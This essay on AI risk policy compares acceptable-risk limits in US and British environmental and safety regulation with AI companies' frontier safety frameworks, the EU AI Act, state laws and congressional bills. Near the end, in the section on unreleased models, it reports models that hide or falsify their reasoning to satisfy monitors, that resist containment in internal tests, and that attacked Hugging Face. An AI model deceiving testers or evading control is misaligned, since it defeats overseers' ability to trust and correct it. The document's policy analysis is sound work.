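The same part of the opinion put the burden on OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. An industry witness had estimated that exposure under the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of at most 1 in 2,000 for each worker. OSHA rejected the estimate, pointing to seven excess leukaemia deaths among about 600 workers with higher exposures, but it never said what risk it considered significant.

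In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented and accused the plurality of ignoring the statute's plain meaning. He had a point, because Congress had told OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health", and that instruction does not contain the word "significant". In practice, OSHA continued to set many limits according to what was feasible. The National Academies report that the limits OSHA revised in the 1980s left lifetime risks as high as 39 in 1,000, for acrylonitrile. The average American worker's risk of dying on the job was about 3 in 1,000 over a career.

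### Lifetime and yearly risk

EPA states its limits per lifetime and HSE per year, so the same "1 in 10,000" means very different things. Dividing a small lifetime risk by the number of years gives the yearly risk, so EPA's 1 in 10,000 over 70 years is about 1.4 in a million a year. HSE's limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, or 100 in a million, which is 70 times as high.

Over 70 years, HSE's limit adds up to a risk of about 7 in 1,000, the same as EPA's estimate of the highest risk near coke plants before the benzene rule. EPA's figure of 1.4 in a million a year is close to HSE's broadly acceptable level, so on paper, EPA starts to presume a risk is unacceptable at about the point where HSE usually stops asking for improvements.

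EPA counts cases of cancer, however, while HSE counts deaths. Some patients survive, so EPA's limit allows even fewer deaths than the conversion suggests. EPA also uses a deliberately high estimate of the risk to someone who never leaves the most polluted spot, so the real risk at its limit is probably lower than 1 in 10,000. HSE derived its limits from records of actual deaths.

HSE's limit is stricter in scope, however, because it covers all the risks that an activity poses to a person, while EPA's covers one type of source at a time. EPA assessed vents, storage tanks and equipment leaks separately, even when one chemical plant had all three. A neighbour could therefore face nearly the maximum risk from each, much as the FAA's old rules set a separate limit for each of three hazards from a rocket launch. EPA considers nearby sources when it judges acceptability, but it has no fixed limit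 for the total risk.

Even three sources at the limit would together pose a risk of only about 4 in a million a year. EPA's limit is clearly stricter for a neighbour of one plant, but 70 is only a rough measure of the difference.

### Congress, EPA and the courts

Congress required an "ample margin of safety", EPA chose the numbers, and the courts decided whether those numbers met the requirement. Disagreements among them took years to resolve. EPA listed benzene as hazardous in 1977 but did not issue the rule until 1989, a period that spanned six administrators. By then, makers of maleic anhydride, one of the five industries EPA had planned to regulate, had switched from benzene to butane because butane was cheaper.

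Progress on other pollutants was no faster. Sawey, Holtgrave and Graham (1991), in *The Potential Health Benefits of Controlling Hazardous Air Pollutants*, counted only eight for which EPA had proposed or issued standards under this part of the Act. In 1990 Congress therefore brought back the technology-based approach as a first step, requiring controls based on what the best-performing plants achieve. Within eight years, EPA must review the remaining risk using the benzene criteria, which apply the court's health test, and tighten the standards if necessary.

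The benzene method is still in force in 2026, but EPA wants to limit how often the agency can use it. The dispute concerns ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. EPA reviewed the remaining risk from sterilisation plants in 2006 and found it acceptable. In 2016 its scientists concluded that the gas was a much more potent carcinogen than they had thought. EPA then reviewed the risk again and set stricter limits in 2024.

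The following year, President Trump gave 41 plants two more years to comply, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. In March 2026, EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) proposed to withdraw the stricter risk-based limits. EPA now argues that Congress authorised only one risk review for each industry, because the Act expressly requires technology reviews every eight years but has no such requirement for risk reviews. It has also tentatively concluded that the 2016 finding is highly uncertain, according to *EPA set to flip-flop on widely used chemical's cancer threat* (Reilly, 2026). The consultancy ALL4 notes that another final rule EPA issued that month left out limits based on a second risk review.

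Earthjustice's *Comments on EPA's Proposal to Repeal Public Health Regulations for Ethylene Oxide* argues that the Act obliges EPA to repeat its risk reviews. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026), by a group of former EPA staff, calls the proposal "irretrievably flawed" on both legal and public health grounds. EPA's reading has some support in the text, but it is hard to reconcile with the agency's position in 2006. EPA then declined commenters' request to allow for new homes that might be built closer to the plants, partly because it could revisit any rule if the evidence changed. If EPA now adopts the one-review reading, an industry it has already reviewed will keep a risk finding based on old science, and later evidence of danger will count only if it can justify a change through the technology review.

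### AI harms without a dose

EPA can enforce a limit of 1 in 10,000 because it can convert that risk into an amount of gas. According to Sawey and colleagues, scientists establish whether a chemical causes cancer, estimate how the risk rises with the dose, work out how much people breathe, and combine the results. The estimate of how risk rises with dose usually comes from animals that receive far more of the chemical than people do. EPA then extends the line relating dose to risk from those high doses down to low ones.

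Suppose each microgram of a pollutant per cubic metre of air adds a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 then allows 10 micrograms per cubic metre, and a goal of 1 in a million allows 0.1, both of which an inspector can measure.

The assumption that risk rises in a straight line with dose may be wrong. The D.C. Circuit warned that a straight line shows some risk at every dose "because of the rules of arithmetic rather than because of any knowledge". EPA uses a high estimate of risk because of this uncertainty. A new study can still raise the calculated risk even if emissions don't rise, as happened with ethylene oxide.

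AI harms rarely have an equivalent of a dose. A regulator can measure a model's training compute, test scores or number of users, but nobody has shown how the chance of a serious attack rises with any of them. In the earlier hospital example, the added risk rose because new groups of attackers appeared, while the model stayed the same.

The available evidence also comes mostly from weaker models. Toxicologists observe harm at high doses and estimate downwards, but AI developers would have to estimate upwards, to abilities that no released model has had. EPA's practice of using a high estimate does not solve this. With so little data, an analyst could reach a figure high enough to rule out almost any model or low enough to permit it, depending on how cautious the analyst was.

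A de minimis limit for severe AI misuse, such as an added 1-in-a-million risk of death, would therefore be nearly impossible to check, though easy to write. Such a limit could work for common harms that companies can count directly, such as driverless car crashes per mile, because a long enough record gives the rate without a dose estimate.

The two steps can be taken in the same order even when there is no dose to measure. A developer could decide how much help with building a weapon would be unacceptable before calculating the cost of delaying a release. If the model gave that much help, releasing it would be unacceptable even if no better safeguards existed, as with the hypothetical pollutant at 99 parts per million and Britain's ban on 2-naphthylamine.

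The 1980 decision is a poor model for AI law. A regulator that had to prove a significant risk before acting would often lack the data to do so, even if the danger were real. HSE puts the burden of proof on the operator, and Stevens himself noted that Congress had sometimes required the regulated party to prove that a substance was safe.

The sequence Congress adopted in 1990 seems more useful. A legislature could require developers to match the industry's best safeguards now and have a regulator review the remaining risk later. Eight years would be far too long to wait to review an AI model, and the law should explicitly require repeated reviews.

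## The limits AI companies set for themselves

Developers have set their own limits while legislatures work out what to require. Most of these limits stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in 2024, in which companies promised to define intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues note that each company could define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. A company could therefore keep the promise without saying how likely or how severe a harm it would accept, and most did so.

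### What the companies have promised

OpenAI comes closest to putting a number on harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. The company counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The hospital attack in the earlier example, with 100 deaths and $500 million in damage, falls far below that. A risk threshold also needs a maximum acceptable probability of severe harm, which OpenAI does not state.

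OpenAI sorts models into levels by ability. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new ways of causing severe harm, and it needs safeguards while still in development. An internal safety group advises, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

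A model reached the Critical level for the first time in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that level of hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could still release Astra after it crossed the threshold, but the company had to strengthen its safeguards.

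By then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's August report, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), which put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. The rewrite followed Astra's test results and a breach in which unreleased AI models attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company that revises its rules just as a model reaches the top level is learning from experience or making it easier to release a product.

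Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives no figure for severity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes catastrophic risk in words, with "existential threats" as one example. It has four capability thresholds:

- help with making known chemical or biological weapons
- help with making new ones that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19
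- AI systems trusted with sensitive work that could plausibly sabotage it, with catastrophic results later
- AI systems that automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams

Cyberattacks, one of OpenAI's three categories, have no threshold of their own.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely. For new biological weapons, the company promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, but it recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not get significant help by tricking a model or stealing it. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting the industry standard unilaterally.

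Anthropic has retreated from the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026 it has promised to publish Risk Reports, now every three to six months, that explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear about it afterwards.

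The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. That seems fair, but the old promise was becoming hard to apply even in good faith, because it depended on knowing whether a model had crossed a threshold. Earlier in February, Anthropic (2026) had judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was still below a threshold for automated AI research. It admitted that ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it wanted.

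Anthropic has since redefined that threshold twice. A model now reaches it if it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its previous pace, plausibly because of automation. If progress from human work fell to half its former speed and AI tools made up the difference, AI would account for half of all progress, but the models would not meet the second test. Anthropic defends this by saying that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and in this case the overall pace would not have changed.

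Google DeepMind and Meta also base their limits on what a model can do and name no acceptable probability of harm. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows the general release of a model that has reached a "critical capability level" only after an internal governance body accepts a written case for its safety. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack if the company could not mitigate the risk. Meta could keep developing, but not release, a model that would only give significant help towards such an attack.

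### From a capability to a harm

These companies say little about how their capability thresholds relate to the amount of harm they would accept. Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to connect them. A company can use a risk threshold directly, as is usual in other industries, by estimating a model's risk and adding safeguards until the estimate falls below the threshold. It can also use the threshold indirectly, by working out which abilities would push the risk above it and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Those abilities become the capability thresholds, and the company decides each release by testing the model for them. American nuclear regulators similarly use their risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate.

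Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a biological attack that kills thousands. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that 100 small groups try to make a biological weapon each year. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and a group that succeeds has a 1 in 10 chance of killing thousands. Without the model, the yearly risk is 100 × 1/100,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000.

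The limit therefore allows the model to double the existing risk. If the model helps only with production, the capability threshold is the point at which it doubles a group's chance of producing the weapon. A model could reach that point through fairly small improvements. If production takes five steps and the model makes each one 15% more likely to succeed, the chance of completing all five doubles, because 1.15<sup>5</sup> is about 2. Testers would need to detect a 15% improvement on a single step.

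If tests showed that a new model would raise each group's chance of production to 5 in 100,000, the yearly risk would be 5 in 10,000, and the model would add four times as much risk as the limit allows. The company could release it only with safeguards that stop at least three-quarters of the help it would give these groups. OpenAI's framework has no such figure. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance.

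A company that works backwards doesn't need a new risk estimate for every release, but the result is only as good as the original risk model. As in the hospital example, testing the AI model would not reveal that more groups were trying than the company had assumed.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating a risk threshold. A company that sets its limit before it sees the test results can't so easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A threshold also lets the company compare different dangers and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. The company can replace one safeguard with a better one without rewriting its policy, because the threshold limits the harm and doesn't prescribe how to prevent it. But they also note that risk estimates are unreliable, that a general-purpose model has many uses, and that setting a threshold requires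 value judgements, such as how much benefit justifies a given risk and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor.

The objection about value judgements is the weakest, since a company that releases a model has made those judgements anyway. Unreliable estimates are a more serious problem. But letting risk thresholds only inform decisions, as Koessler and colleagues advise, gives up part of their main advantage, because a company that treats its own limit as one consideration among several can still find reasons to exceed it.

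### How outsiders rate the frameworks

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated all of them for the risk-management group SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They drew up 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, supported by quotations and reasons. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and who oversees the work.

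Overall scores ranged from 8% for the developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating a risk tolerance, the raters' term for a risk threshold. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could check.

A framework that matched the highest score on every criterion would score 54% overall, with 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes risk thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can copy governance from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier models are still in development. That does not explain why seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which is standard in other high-risk industries and requires no new science.

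The scores are based on what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, and companies get credit for having a commitment, whatever its quality. The criteria also follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the raters, so a company with a different approach to safety starts at a disadvantage. The rating predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

The rewrite probably made Anthropic's reasoning easier to follow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the company's case into numbered claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. One claim is that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and another is that a severe and pervasive form that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". This is an improvement because critics can challenge each claim separately. But a reader could accept every claim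 without knowing whether the remaining risk was too high, because Anthropic still has not said how much risk is too much.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

A company can avoid the question of how much total risk is acceptable by asking only how much its own model adds. That amount depends on the baseline, and companies use several. For its High biological threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead, it may also consider the risks that other companies' current models pose anyway. Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" implies a comparison with whatever else an attacker could use.

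The choice of baseline can reverse the result. In the biological example, suppose a rival already offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, and all 100 groups can use it. The new model is four times over the limit when compared with the world of 2023, but it adds no risk when compared with the current market, because every group already has the same help.

The rival can make the same argument. Withdrawing either model alone would leave the yearly risk at 5 in 10,000, so each company can truthfully say that its own model makes no difference, even though together they have raised the risk fivefold. In the earlier example of ten models, the total rose in steps of 10%, which someone might have noticed, but here each company's measured contribution is zero. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken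 standards across the industry.

Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk others already impose. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Where the industry-wide risk is high, the company must also explain how its safeguards compare with those of its rivals and what it has done to make the public aware of the danger. These rules make the marginal-risk argument more visible and harder to use, but they do not set a level of total risk above which the company can no longer rely on it.

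### Clauses about rivals

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguard requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

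The check on overall risk is weaker than it sounds because it is a marginal-risk test. Once the careless rival has given all 100 groups the help they need, OpenAI could remove most of its filters without raising the overall risk. The promise to stay more protective than the rival does more to limit the damage, but if the rival has no safeguards, OpenAI could keep that promise with very few.

Anthropic instead describes when it would delay or consider pausing. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can already make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Commercial pressure to release is likely to be strongest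 in that situation.

Both promises to delay also apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic admits it has struggled to define. Neither promise applies unless the company has clear or strong evidence about its competitors.

The companies argue in their defence that restraint by one developer may not make anyone safer. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It says that if it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It wrote in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

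In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), adds that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt better practices. As evidence, he says Anthropic has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then took more interest in the same practices. He concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

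This defence has some force, because in the biological example one company's safeguards achieve nothing while a rival model without safeguards is on the market. But each company judges for itself how careless the others are, and it gains more freedom by judging them harshly. Under HSE's approach, the government would make that judgement, as with the rail operator's fares. Anthropic takes a similar view in its own policy, saying the best solution is probably for third parties to judge which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

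Delay may also hurt a company less than the defence assumes. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Reports differ on what it delayed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a delay to training, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a pause in the release and reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. One market reaction to a short delay is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors will tolerate some restraint.

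### Models that staff consider too dangerous to release

A week before that announcement, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were far more powerful than any publicly released model, and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

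The sources are anonymous, and their number does not show what share of staff agrees with them. One concern they raised is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write out a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. A company that relies on capability thresholds needs tests that show what a model can do and is inclined to do, and a reassuring result may be very weak evidence of either if the model can deceive the testers.

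The frameworks also give employees little basis for objecting that a risk is too high. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 staff and lets employees report breaches of the policy anonymously. But an employee could show only that the company had skipped a procedure, not that it had exceeded a limit, whereas an engineer at a British nuclear plant could compare the risk with a published figure.

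Both companies replied to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even when doing so hurts its own interests. It said it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow time for better security.

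Anthropic's reply also applies to a proposal that some staff are debating, to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only inside the company. That would prevent misuse by customers, but a model that its developer cannot control could still do harm from inside the company, and a release threshold would never apply to it. The companies have begun to extend their rules beyond release. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already assessed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this would be a full safety case like those that nuclear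 and aviation companies prepare, but OpenAI described that as a distant goal and was still working on a framework for it.

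## Laws on frontier models and the power to refuse a release

A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes, so lawmakers in the European Union and three American states have begun to require such frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this approach. These laws make a company's promises harder to drop, but they do not specify how likely a disaster may be before the company has to hold a model back.

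### The European rules

The EU's AI Act contains two sets of rules on acceptable risk. One applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9(5) requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify who judges this or by what standard. For most of the uses it lists, the provider may certify its own system, so in practice the provider decides. A national authority can later order a dangerous system off the market. These rules do not apply yet, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported.

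The other set covers general-purpose models. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and can show that it complies by following a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in 2025. Under the Code, a developer must write acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. These are usually tiers of model ability, and must be measurable. The developer must also explain why a model that meets the criteria is safe enough, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

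The developer must apply its criteria with a safety margin, because tests can miss some of a model's abilities, the model can improve after testing, and safeguards can fail. In the earlier biological example, a company's limit allowed a model to double a group's chance of producing a weapon. Suppose users typically get a third more help from a model than testers do. A model that multiplies the chance by 1.6 in tests may then multiply it by 2.1 in use. To keep the figure in use at or below 2, the company would have to set its working limit for tests at 1.5. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size.

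The developer does most of the checking, with some help from outside evaluators, and reports to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and to make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it does not approve models before release. Signing the Code is optional, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

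### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

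These conditions exclude many serious harms. The hospital attack in the earlier example kills 100 people, which is enough to meet California's threshold. But if criminals direct the attack and the model only assists them, it does not count, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only those that the model carries out largely by itself. Ten separate attacks that kill 40 people each would not count either, because the deaths must come from a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft bill of June 2026 left out the single-incident condition.

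A large developer (one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model reaches them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. No state agency can refuse a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework, so a company whose framework commits it to little has few commitments it can be penalized for breaking.

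New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It is now close to California's law but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours. The stronger version that the legislature passed in 2025 banned the release of any model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban. The ban didn't set a numerical threshold either, but a court could have decided what was unreasonable, so the developer would not have made the final decision.

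Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027, adds a requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats all three state laws as rules about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If the state sets no limit on risk, an auditor can check whether a company followed its framework but has no basis for objecting that the framework allows too much risk.

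| Law | In force | Who sets the limit | Unit of harm | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | From December 2027 | Provider | No figure | Usually the provider | National authorities, after the system is on the market |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, general-purpose models | Yes, though signing the Code is optional | Developer, which must justify it | No figure; tiers of model ability | Developer, outside evaluators, AI Office | European Commission, after release |
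| California SB 53 | Yes | Developer | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Developer, with reports to the state | No state agency |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Developer | Close to California's | Developer, with reports to the state | No state agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Developer | Similar to California's | Independent auditors from 2028 | No state agency |

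### A harm without a probability

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. California's law covers disasters of almost the same size but sets no limit on their probability. A developer there could accept a 1% chance of such a disaster every year, fifty times HSE's limit, and still comply if it published its framework and followed it.

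According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), there are roughly five frontier labs. If each accepted a 1% chance of disaster a year and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster within a decade would be about 40%, even if no lab broke the law.

California's law comes closest to stating a probability with the words "foreseeable and material", which determine which risks a developer must deal with but not how much risk may remain afterward. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but this review concerns which models and companies the law covers.

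The three state laws define the harm and let the developer decide what probability of it to tolerate. The European rules are vaguer about harm, since the Act describes systemic risk only in words such as serious effects on public health or safety. But they are stricter about which risks are acceptable, because a developer has to defend its criteria to an authority that can act against it. How much this stricter approach matters will depend on whether the Commission ever rejects a company's criteria as too loose.

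Koessler and colleagues favoured capability thresholds because they doubted risk estimates, and those doubts are also a reasonable defence of leaving a numerical risk limit out of the law. Regulators could also compare published frameworks before choosing a common limit. Omitting the limit makes sense as a temporary arrangement, but none of these laws sets a date for choosing one, and the EPA defined acceptable risk for carcinogens only after a court ordered it to.

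Courts may reach the question sooner in AI as well. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A judge who granted that request would set a threshold for one company, with little guidance from statutes.

### The White House accord

The main federal instrument is a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported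 that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

The government may have more influence over releases than the accord suggests. An executive order in June set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, companies already face a kind of veto with no published standard. Outsiders can't tell how much risk the reviewing officials will accept, and they have the same complaint about the companies.

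### Anthropic's proposals

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. A waiting period is easy to check, but it is another proxy, like training compute. Ninety days might not be enough for some models, depending on what the testers find in that time.

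A month earlier, Politico had obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models. The companies could pay these evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

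This draft uses the word "imminent" instead of a probability, which sets a very high bar for blocking a release. A model that adds one hospital attack every fifty years doesn't pose an imminent risk in any ordinary sense, even though that rate is a hundred times HSE's limit for a disaster of that size. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic told Politico that these were sensible policies it had advocated since June. Hashim's criticism seems right at least about the blocking power, because officials who must wait until a disaster is imminent cannot enforce a limit on its yearly probability.

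### The three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act differ most in who would write the standard. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so developers would still write their own limits, although the government could overrule them in dangerous cases. An earlier version, from July, would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, but it would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits and incident reports, as the blog Policy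 Gradients explains. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence from the regulator before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to test models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes furthest. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast capabilities grow. The Secretary could start issuing emergency orders to halt models almost at once, but most of the other measures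 would take 18 months to begin.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who would set the limit | What it would limit | Who would check | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Companies | Company controls, not a level of harm | Internal and external auditors, boards | The company |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal in an essay | Not settled | Risky training and the pace of development | Outside testers, evaluators inside companies | Government, which could block training |
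| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced | Congress | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Registered evaluators | Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Developer, mostly | Dangerous models, without binding standards | Independent organisations | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Federal regulator | Release without approval | Independent organisations | Commerce Department |
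| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government | Models below government standards, and the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary |

All three proposals would leave much for the Commerce Department to decide, just as Congress let the FAA set the launch limit and EPA set the cancer limit. This division of work is normal, but EPA's history suggests that a statute should also give the agency a deadline for stating how much risk it will accept.

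The chances of passage have improved but are still not good. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Democrats then won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and the president, who called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September, could veto any that pass.

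### The case for public authorities

Norway lets offshore oil companies write their own risk acceptance criteria. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) examine this practice and argue that the authorities should set the criteria instead, because an operator's activities impose losses on other people, which economists call externalities. An operator that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore choose a looser criterion than society would, even if it is honest and calculates correctly.

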